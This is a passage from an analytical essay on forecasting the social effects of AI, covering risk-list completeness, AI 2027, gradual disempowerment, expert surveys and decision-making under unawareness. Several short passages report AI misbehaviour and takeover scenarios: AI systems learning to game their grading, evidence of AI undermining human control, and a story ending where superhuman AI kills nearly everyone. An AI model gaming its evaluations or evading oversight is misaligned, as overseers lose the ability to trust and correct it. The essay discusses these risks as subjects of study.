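The result depends heavily on which entries we count as the same, and that is harder to decide for risks than for fish. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal data or to freedom from government surveillance. A strict judge would find fewer matches between the two lists than a lenient judge would.

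| Entries judged to be the same | Joint list | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 200 | 120 |
| 20 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 30 | 60 | 67 | 7 |

False entries are another problem because they can inflate the estimate. Unlike a fish in a net, a listed effect may not be real, because it may never happen. If each team's list has 10 false entries, none of them among the 20 entries the teams share, removing them leaves 30 and 40 effects. The estimated total then falls to 60.

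A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the teams work independently. Teams that read the same papers tend to find the same effects and miss the same ones. Suppose there are 100 effects, half of them widely discussed and half hardly discussed at all. The first team finds 70 percent of the widely discussed effects and the second finds 90 percent, but each finds only 10 percent of the others. On average, they would get these results:

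| | Effects that exist | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely discussed | 50 | 35 | 45 | 31.5 |
| Hardly discussed | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 50 | 32 |

The teams have again found 40 and 50 effects, but now 32 effects are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 40 × 50/32 = 62.5. Their joint list has 58 effects, so they would think it was missing four or five, when it is actually missing 42. The more their lists overlap, the more complete the teams think the joint list is, even when the lists overlap because the teams have read the same things.

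The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks only at jobs and the other only at security, their lists will share few entries. For AI, an estimate that is too low seems more likely, because people who write these lists usually read and cite the earlier ones.

For the same reason, it would be a mistake to take much comfort from the number of documents in the Repository. If each document has a chance *p* of including a particular effect, and the documents are independent, then

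chance that all 74 leave it out = (1 − *p*)^74

If each of the 74 documents has a one in three chance of including an effect, the average rate for the subdomains, at least one will almost certainly include it. If each has a 3 percent chance, about the rate for AI welfare, there is a 10 percent chance that all 74 leave it out. At 1 percent, the chance of omission is 48 percent. The true chances of omission are probably higher, because documents that borrow from one another give an effect fewer than 74 separate chances to appear. A planner looking for missing effects would do better to ask a psychiatrist, a commodity trader and a college admissions officer to make lists without reading any of the documents.

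The formula also assumes a closed pond, with no fish hatching or dying between the two catches. The effects of a technology are probably not a fixed set if some of them depend on future discoveries. Suppose AI had 100 important effects in 2021, and another 50 had arisen by 2026. Two independent teams working in 2021 could have correctly estimated the total at 100, but by 2026 that estimate would have been 50 too low. If instead one team found 40 effects in 2021 and the other found 75 in 2026, with 20 in common, the formula would give 150, which is right for 2026 but does not include any effects that arise later.

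If old effects end as new ones begin, even the estimate of the present total is wrong. Suppose that by 2026, 50 of the original 100 effects had ended and 50 new ones had begun. Only 20 of the first team's 40 would still exist. A second team that found half of the current effects would list 50, of which about 10 would match the first team's list, and the formula would give a total of 200 instead of 100.

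## What can still be forecast about transformative AI?

Some forecasts about AI can be useful even when a list of its effects has large gaps. Someone who has never thought of chatbot delusions or memory prices may still predict correctly that AI will write more software next year. How much the gaps matter depends on the kind of forecast.

| Kind of forecast | Example | How a missing effect could spoil it |
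|---|---|---|
| A specific social effect | Fewer students choose computer science | It could cancel the listed effect, or matter more than anything on the list |
| A trend in capability or computing power | AI completes longer and longer software tasks | It could bend the trend, for example by making chips scarce |
| A conditional claim | If nobody slows AI down, it will replace programmers by 2029 | It could break the link between the condition and the result |
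| A claim that many paths lead to one outcome | People lose influence over governments, whichever jobs AI takes first | It could be an obstacle that blocks most of the paths |

The limits of forecasting are most serious for specific social effects, because a planner needs to know the important effects and cannot tell which are missing from a forecast. In May 2026, researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that AI's effects on society are too diffuse to describe with high confidence, and that researchers greatly neglect the subject. They recommended studying how people use AI and running field tests that start small and expand, as drug trials do.

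One of their examples was a study by Dai and colleagues of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported it. Because the users were already attached, this was early detection rather than a forecast, but six months' notice is useful to a regulator. Small trials can show whether a user becomes attached to a chatbot, but not what happens to a school when half its pupils are attached, a limit that Ogburn would have recognised.

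### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, as a story. They started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, reports that they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

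*AI 2027* tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026, its progress on algorithms is 50 percent faster than it would be without AI. By mid-2027, the company has automated most of its research and progress is ten times as fast. An arms race with China discourages caution, and by the end of the year there is an AI far more capable than any human. In one ending this AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down in time to build systems it can control.

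A story as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, because each added detail lowers its probability. Kokotajlo and his colleagues knew this and called the story one of many possible futures. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, though they thought it would probably come somewhat later. They trusted the chapters up to 2026 more than the rest, because those mostly extended existing trends. From 2027 on, AI in the story speeds up AI research, and they thought events could move about five times faster or slower than described.

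In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project compared the story with events and estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the story's speed. The chapter on the automation of coding had held up well, but a chapter in which China's government merges the country's AI projects had not. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI. The technical forecasts were therefore more accurate than those of political and public reactions, as one would expect from the table. But the forecasters were assessing their own predictions and had only a few to assess.

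Their dates have moved in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The mid-2026 update added a simple way to estimate the date. Suppose AI makes programmers *U* times as fast today, that the gain (*U* − 1) doubles every *d* months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. Then

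months remaining = *d* × log₂(19/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates are *U* = 2 and *d* = 5, which give about 21 months. If programmers are only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the formula gives 44 months. If they are 4 times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, it gives 13 months. So even people who accept the trend can differ by about two and a half years in their forecasts because they disagree about how much faster programmers are now.

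Kokotajlo took some comfort that two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates. This agreement is weak evidence, for the same reason that overlapping lists of risks prove little. The same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that it may have leaned towards numbers that confirmed its views.

The group also made a more important revision by clarifying what its dates mean. It had never settled whether it was predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. It now predicts the second, assuming that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts therefore would not be proved false if people read them and slowed AI down in response, but a government cannot treat them as predictions of what will happen under its own policy.

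### The case for gradual adaptation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the main rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as *AI 2027*. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society at the pace that people and organisations change. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

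Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing a method, building products on it and adopting those products as separate steps. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first. Companies still have to find uses for it, retrain staff, rewrite rules and settle who is liable when it fails, and they are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors because they first had to reorganize their buildings and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic effects of AI to take decades.

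This forecast is about pace and does not depend on knowing what the effects will be. If it is right, people will have time to notice unlisted effects and respond. The coding figures from 2026 partly support it, since software releases grew far less than coding activity. It would fail if AI could also do the adapting, by redesigning the work, writing the procedures and checking the results. It is also less reassuring about effects inside an AI company, where a new system can have an effect without any customers.

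Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with members of the *AI 2027* team for the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on. Both sides accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. Their remaining dispute is narrower and mostly about whether and when such systems will exist.

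### Gradual disempowerment and its critic

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues also published in 2025, describes how people could lose control slowly, without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work more cheaply, that need disappears, and voting and shopping may not be enough to keep governments and companies serving people. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to please its citizens. Citizens who earn little have less influence over what companies make, and AI may also produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes what they want.

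Kulveit and colleagues do not need to know which trade AI takes over first or which country goes furthest. They argue that many changes push in one direction, which Ogburn called convergence. Gaps in the list of paths do not hurt such an argument. If ten independent paths each have a 5 percent chance of leading to an outcome, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

If twenty independent paths lead to an outcome and each has a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 64 percent. But the paths may all depend on one condition, such as AI becoming a cheap substitute for nearly all human work. Suppose that condition has a 30 percent chance and each path's overall chance remains 5 percent. Then ten paths give a total of 25 percent, twenty give 29 percent, and the total can't exceed 30 percent however many paths there are. Critics of a convergent argument are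 therefore best served by looking for what the paths have in common.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises a scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that people will not put up much resistance and for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, a loss of influence in one area causes losses in others, but hardly anyone forms a movement, goes on strike or changes the law. Jedlička thinks this is a milder form of technological determinism.

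He lists several mechanisms that could turn events in another direction. People act on what they believe about AI, so workers who blame it for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the cause. Early choices, such as whether companies let anyone download their models, can be hard to reverse. Europe, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so a uniform worldwide slide is less likely. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resent machines that tell them what to do.

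Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which people's responses to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI's development. These responses can come before the breakthrough and may prevent it, which would make the forecast self-defeating. He does not say when the social singularity might happen or how likely it is, and he accepts that his mechanisms are not yet a procedure for building scenarios.

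Jedlička's history gives mixed support to his argument. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but by his own account such revolts often had little lasting effect, and the power looms spread. Hollywood writers, however, won limits on the use of AI when they went on strike in 2023, because the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to fade, so resistance may work well early on and badly later. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth, unopposed decline in human influence is unlikely. That makes the path less predictable, but it does not show that people would end up with more influence.

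### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel about AI. The panel's founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which Narayanan co-authored, drew on 339 experts. The panel also includes about 60 "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

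In the survey of April and May 2026, panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts on average gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. They therefore saw about a one in three chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040.

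Of the participating experts and superforecasters, 264 had also answered this question in the panel's first survey nine months earlier. In this group, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals moved by less than one level in either direction.

These answers give the expected size of the effects but almost no detail about what the effects will be. The survey also included questions about a few social effects over the next 20 years. About 73 percent of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 68 percent thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 51 percent of superforecasters. These forecasts give the direction of an effect but not its size or mechanism, and nobody will be able to check them for years.

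The median expert also gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The median date, if this happens, was 2050. Because the forecast is about the panel's agreement, a panellist who is 90 percent sure that AGI will exist, but sees a one in nine chance that the panel would not recognise it, should answer 80 percent. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raised a similar problem with another of the panel's questions. It recommended replacing that question with a direct one about the probability of AI progress, and adding further questions that can be scored. The panel's organisers corrected their description of the results but thought the main findings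 stood.

Even on the trend questions, good forecasters have made errors, nearly always by underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts in a 2022 tournament gave probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent to the scores that language models later reached in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters gave 9, 7 and 20 percent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in forecasts from the following years. The main exception was AI company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

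METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task that an AI can complete 80 percent of the time, judged by how long a human expert would need. When the 2026 survey opened, the figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had already happened.

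### Does faster discovery make society harder to foresee?

AI is also producing knowledge that experts did not expect. The school method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, called matrices, takes about *n*³ steps. Over decades, mathematicians had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the best possible exponent to be 2, the lowest value not ruled out. In November 2026, as Andreas Maier reported that month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Doubling the width of the tables therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 under the old record and the 4 that many had hoped for.

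Nobody could have put this result on a list of AI's effects in 2021, for the reason Popper gave. But its effect on society may be slight. The exponent describes only very large matrices and ignores constant factors in the running time, and earlier record-breaking methods were impractical on real computers. If someone does find a practical version, AI will become cheaper to train and run, but a forecaster could have listed that effect without knowing the exponent. A discovery can also make the future easier to predict by ruling something out, as the proof did with an exponent of 2.

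What matters more for social effects is the delay between a discovery and its use. Suppose a forecaster looks 20 years ahead, and discoveries take a fixed time to reach the public. The discoveries that will matter by then but do not exist yet number

discoveries per year × (20 − delay in years)

A forecaster looking 20 years ahead might ask how many of the discoveries that will affect society by then have yet to be made. If discoveries take 20 years to have an effect, the answer is zero, however fast scientists work. Everything that will matter already exists, which was Ogburn's reason for optimism. If the delay is 5 years and scientists make 10 important discoveries a year, 150 are still to come. If AI raises the rate to 50 a year, there are 750. Faster discovery therefore harms forecasting most when adoption also speeds up. If adoption is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, forecasters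 would keep much of their warning time, although they would have more inventions to consider together.

AI might also improve forecasting. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, but that prediction now looks doubtful. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) abandons his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, because they had taken five of the top ten places in a forecasting contest that August. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that by November AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

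A traditional forecasting question names an event and a date, so skill at answering such questions does not help anyone find effects that nobody has named. It could still help with the hardest part of making a list, deciding what to leave out. If a program gave good odds on each of ten thousand candidate effects, a planner could rule out most of the false ones. Nobody has yet shown that accuracy about next month's election carries over to social changes ten years away. Alexander treats conditional questions as a problem still to solve, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has begun asking AI models such questions, including how the risk of catastrophe would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

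### Alarm or reassurance?

Estimates of the worst outcome differ widely. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI with human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the expert panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. A takeover and a catastrophe may not be the same event, and "high" is not a number. But if Christiano meant even 10 percent, his estimate is more than thirty times the panel's for about the same period.

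People on both sides can appeal to the limits of foresight. One may argue that since nobody can list what AI will do, it might well do something terrible. Another may answer that nobody can list it, so predictions of doom are guesswork. In both cases, the honest response to doubt about a forecast is to give it less weight and to rely more on whatever one would have believed without it:

revised estimate = *w* × forecast + (1 − *w*) × background estimate

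Suppose the background estimate is 5 percent and each side gives its own forecast half the weight (*w* = 0.5). A forecast of 90 percent falls to 47.5 percent, and a forecast of 0.3 percent rises to about 2.7 percent. Doubt can therefore weaken the case for either alarm or reassurance, and it changes a forecast more the further that forecast is from the background estimate.

Evidence about mechanisms is more useful. Christiano worries that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Researchers can look for that behaviour now, without a list of social effects. Participants at the Singapore meeting in May 2026 thought that evidence of AI systems undermining human control was growing, but that the systems were not yet capable enough to escape that control. Christiano spoke six months later about systems that will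 exist by 2029, so his warning is compatible with their view. Slow adoption is the mechanism behind the case for gradual adaptation, and researchers can measure whether adoption remains slow.

People will still disagree about the background estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with earlier technologies, none of which has taken control of anything. Jedlička warns that this record suffers from survivorship bias, because if an invention had killed everyone, no one would be left to count it. Someone who expects AI to surpass human abilities may think the arrival of a more capable species is a better comparison. The closest case is the arrival of humans, which went badly for many other species.

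## How should anyone decide when the effects cannot all be listed?

Governments and companies have to make decisions about new technologies while people still disagree about what will happen. The British researcher David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

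*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have anticipated the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now the harms are obvious, but cities, jobs and other industries depend on cars, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma in practice, risks have been harder to manage when they work through newly discovered mechanisms, when they depend heavily on how people respond, and when the technology is a broad capability with vague boundaries. AI arguably meets all three conditions.

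### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Like Popper, he thought mistakes were inevitable, so he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He also wanted them to keep several technologies available so that they did not depend on any one.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the features that Collingridge thought made a technology hard to correct. Such a technology takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. Nuclear power was one of his examples. A country with many small generators can change course more easily, but it gives up some economies of scale.

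Forecasts can make the inflexibility worse. Electricity planners who fear shortages may set their demand forecasts high and build large power stations. Customers then use the extra electricity, which makes the forecast look correct. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle", the opposite of a self-defeating forecast. He also warned that a few experts can dominate a field and hide its mistakes, as Robert Kehoe did with lead.

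Genus and Stirling found that later researchers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but pay much less attention to his remedy. They value the remedy because it lets people judge a technology by qualities it has now, such as flexibility and openness to criticism, without forecasting its effects. But Collingridge did not explain how to decide who counts as affected, or how people with little power could influence the decision. His preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which require large changes quickly. Small steps can add up to a large change, but they may take too long.

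### What is it worth to be able to withdraw?

Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of producing a gain of 10 and a 20 percent chance of producing a loss of 30. If adoption is permanent, its average value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

If people can withdraw the technology when it proves harmful, at a loss of only 5, the average value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7

The ability to withdraw is therefore worth 5, and people should be willing to pay up to that much for a design that allows it. It is worth less if they might not notice the harm in time. If their chance of noticing is *q*, the average value is

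2 + 5*q*

If there is an even chance of noticing the harm, the ability to withdraw the technology is worth only 2.5. Officials could have ended the sale of leaded petrol in almost any year, but the poison acted slowly and the industry paid for the research, so *q*, the chance of noticing the harm, was low.

Croy objects that nobody can estimate such figures while a technology is new. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because people neither expected the pollution nor had the means to measure it. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, and then the money spent on flexibility would be wasted. And people in a hurry, such as researchers looking for a cure for AIDS, may reasonably accept less flexibility. Croy advises developing several versions of a technology and making sure some are easy to correct. That is sensible, although the flexible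 versions may not survive if a rigid one is cheaper.

The calculation also works only if somebody has listed the harm and given it a probability. The planners who most need the ability to withdraw may therefore be the least willing to pay for it, because a planner who has never thought of the harm will expect a gain of 10 either way and see no reason to pay.

### Why standard models leave out unawareness

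Decision theorists usually describe uncertainty with a set of "states", each a complete description of how the world might be. A person may not know which state is the real one, but the model assumes they understand the whole set. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that such a model cannot usefully represent possibilities that a person has never thought of. One of their examples is someone having a house built who does not foresee that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway.

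They made three assumptions about a person who is unaware of a possibility:

1. The person does not know that it is true, and does not know that they don't know.
2. The person cannot know that they are unaware of that particular possibility.
3. The person is also unaware of being unaware of it.

These seemingly harmless assumptions conflict with the standard assumption that people know whatever is true in every state. Suppose a planner is unaware that chatbots might worsen delusions. The planner is then also unaware of being unaware of it, and so does not know that the statement "I do not know that I am unaware of this" is true. But that statement is true in every state, because nobody can know which particular possibility they are unaware of. So the planner does not know something that is true in every state, which the standard model does not allow.

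In symbols, let *U*(*E*) be the states in which the planner is unaware of *E*, *K*(*E*) the states in which the planner knows *E*, and Ω the set of all states. The symbol ¬ means "not", and ⊆ means that every state in the set on the left is also in the set on the right:

*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(Ω)

If the planner always knows Ω, the set on the right is empty, so *U*(*E*) is also empty and nobody in the model is ever unaware of anything.

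Relaxing the standard assumption does not help much. Dekel and colleagues replaced it with the weaker assumption that people who are aware of a possibility know obvious truths about it, such as "if it happens, it happens". Under that assumption, anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

One approach is to model people as having their own, less detailed states, in which a possibility they have never thought of is neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) presents a more general model that allows for unawareness among several people. Such models help an observer describe what a planner has missed, but the planner cannot use them to find out what it is.

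### An entry for the unknown

People can still suspect that they have missed something. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson propose adding a "subjective catch-all" to the list of outcomes, to stand for whatever has been missed. Their main example is a plan to cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour the plan under every other outcome on the list and still reject it, because the catch-all seems likely enough and bad enough to outweigh the rest.

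Suppose the planner in the earlier calculation adds a 10 percent chance of an unlisted harm, which would cause a loss of 30 if adoption is permanent and 5 if people can withdraw.

| Average value | Permanent adoption | Adoption with the option to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Listed outcomes only | 2 | 7 |
| With a 10% chance of an unlisted harm | −1.2 | 5.8 |

The 10 percent is a guess, but the choice between the two kinds of adoption does not depend much on it. Permanent adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of an unlisted harm is below about 6 percent, while adoption with the option to withdraw is worthwhile up to about 58 percent, provided people notice the harm in time.

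Steele and Stefánsson suggest making better guesses by drawing on experience of situations that were similarly new or complex. This is reasonable, but collections of past surprises tend to leave out the technologies that caused none. Steele and Stefánsson also argue that people's present beliefs should match the average of what they expect to believe once they know more. For example, a planner who expects five years of research to reveal, on average, more reasons for worry should already be more worried.

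They accept that the method has limits. They find no general rule for how far people should revise their other beliefs after discovering a new possibility. The catch-all also doesn't help planners who don't suspect that they have missed anything.

### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

Perhaps a planner can ignore unknown effects, because unknown benefits are as likely as unknown harms. Philosophers discuss this idea as part of the problem of cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are in the doctor's position with nearly everything we do, partly because a tiny change in timing can alter which children people conceive. He thought this was a serious objection to judging actions by their consequences.

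The usual reply is that people should act on the consequences they can expect. The doctor had no more reason to fear a tyrant among the woman's descendants than to hope for someone who would stop one. A reply to Lenman's article, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, holds that our ignorance of the distant future counts neither for nor against saving a life, so the decision should rest on the life saved.

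Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this reply for what she calls simple cases, where the evidence about unknown effects is the same for each option. The effects then cancel in expectation, though the actual effects will not. In complex cases, people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions but cannot tell which reasons are stronger, and this uncertainty does not justify treating the effects as equal. AI tutors, for example, might make citizens better informed or leave them dependent on a few companies for what they believe.

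Suppose the listed effects of a policy add up to a gain of 2, and its long-term effects will be either a gain or a loss of 1,000. If the gain and the loss are equally likely, the long-term effects average zero, and the decision depends on the gain of 2. But if the evidence shows only that the chance of a long-term gain is between 40 and 60 percent, the long-term average is somewhere between −200 and +200, and the listed effects make almost no difference to the decision.

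Philosophers dispute both parts of this answer. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that nobody can independently justify treating unforeseeable effects as cancelling out, but that practical reasoning requires doing so. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Reversibility is valuable even when the unknown effects do cancel. Suppose a technology has one unknown effect, which is equally likely to be a gain or a loss of 30. Permanent adoption is worth nothing on average. If people can withdraw at a loss of 5, adoption is worth

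0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 5 = 12.5

If people can give up a technology, they can keep using it when its unexpected effects are good and end those effects when they are bad. A planner who has no idea which to expect therefore still has a reason to prefer such a technology.

### Precaution

Precaution means restricting a technology before anyone has proved that it is harmful. Under a weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, they may not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under a strong form, sellers must show that a product is safe before selling it. Andrews notes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024) that regulators who take a precautionary approach rely on much the same risk assessments as other regulators, but use them to decide whether to allow a technology at all, not just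 how people may use it.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form can forbid inaction too. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves others without a treatment. Since both choices carry a risk, a rule against taking risks forbids both. Sunstein argues that in practice people apply the rule only to the risks they happen to notice. He does not object to the weak form, and he supports special precautions against catastrophes.

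Precaution means giving up a technology's benefits. In the earlier example, a ban would forgo an average gain of only 2 if adoption were permanent, but 7 if people could withdraw. Precaution therefore makes most sense for technologies that nobody can withdraw. It fails if other countries go ahead and the effects cross borders, or if regulators restrict the wrong technology because they have no good way to choose.

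### Introduction as an experiment

Van de Poel argued in 2016 that introducing a new technology amounts to an experiment on society, because some effects appear only when people use it. He proposed conditions similar to those for medical research. Under these conditions, the people in charge should start small, contain possible harm, monitor the results, expand gradually and be able to stop. Those affected should have information and a say, and a legitimate public body should approve the experiment.

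van Lier and colleagues take a similar approach to robots that go on learning after they leave the factory. They compare such robots to a playground, where children will fall but designers can limit the height and soften the ground. The risk that remains should be limited and justified, and people should be able to revise their assessment of it.

Experiments delay the benefits, cost money to monitor and expose the first users to most of the danger. They can also miss rare harms. Bergson and colleagues found psychosis apparently made worse by chatbots in about 1 in 7,700 mental health patients. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 similar patients would have an 88 percent chance of including no such case. It would need about 23,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and one case would not prove that the chatbot had made the psychosis worse.

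Rapid adoption makes this worse. Suppose a product starts with 10,000 users and its main harm takes two years to appear. By then it will have 40,000 users if the number doubles every year, and about 41 million if it doubles every two months. The experiment works only if someone can hold back growth until the results arrive, which a company may not want to do if its competitors won't wait.

Some trials are also impossible to end. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Steele and Stefánsson report that it worked, but that some similar introductions in Australia had worse results. An introduced insect may breed and spread just as well from a small trial as from a large release.

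### Resilience

A resilient society can absorb harm or recover from it, whatever the cause, because it has spare hospital beds, savings, alternative suppliers and people with varied skills. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1988 that societies put too much effort into predicting particular dangers and too little into resilience. Of the three policies, resilience needs the least foresight. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that some event will cause a loss of 30, and that general reserves would halve the loss. The reserves reduce the expected loss by 0.2 × 15 = 3, even if nobody can say what the event will be.

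The reserves cost money every year but go unused in most years, so managers are tempted to cut them. For example, a hospital that uses AI to read scans could keep enough radiologists in practice to manage without it. Their wages would look like waste as long as the AI worked well. But if the hospital dismissed them, it could no longer withdraw the AI or cope when it failed.

Resilience offers little protection against a harm that nobody notices. Lead harmed children for decades without causing an emergency that would have made anyone draw on reserves. Resilience also works badly when the same failure happens everywhere at once. For example, neighbouring hospitals cannot lend each other staff if they all depend on the same faulty system. Reserves also cannot undo a permanent loss, though they can soften it.

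For a technology that spreads quickly and cannot be recalled, experiments give their results too late and resilience only reduces the damage. That leaves precaution, which requires a reason to restrict this technology and not others. A regulator can look for that reason without a complete list of harms by checking, before launch, whether a product will persist for decades, spread without anyone's help or leave its users unable to return to what they had before. Restricting every product with one of these features would also hold back some that are harmless or very useful, as it might have held back CFC refrigerators in 1930.

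## How do laws and company rules treat AI effects that nobody has listed?

Legislatures rarely try to list every effect that a company or agency must consider. Many laws instead limit people's duties to effects that are "reasonably foreseeable", meaning that a careful person in the same position would have expected them. The people closest to a project have to work out what might happen, and a court may later decide whether they thought about it hard enough. They don't have to answer for effects that nobody could have predicted.

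In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. A coal company that propped a mine roof badly could not defend itself by saying that nobody knew which stone would fall. Courts must also decide how far along a chain of effects a duty extends. In 2025 the US Supreme Court interpreted that duty narrowly in a case about a railway.

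### A railway in Utah

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, US federal agencies must write an environmental impact statement before they build, fund or approve a major project that would significantly affect the environment. Once they have described the effects, NEPA does not stop them from approving a harmful project.

Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the Uinta Basin to the national network, so that trains could take its crude oil to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new lines, produced more than 3,600 pages of analysis and approved the railway in December 2021. Environmental groups and a Colorado county challenged the approval in a federal appeals court.

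*Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an essay critical of the eventual outcome, orders the effects by their distance from the project. The nearest come from building and running the line, followed by extra oil drilling in the basin, accidents and spills on other lines, and pollution from refineries hundreds of miles away. The Board had considered some of the more distant effects and estimated the number of new wells. The appeals court ruled that the Board should have done more, because these effects were reasonably foreseeable.

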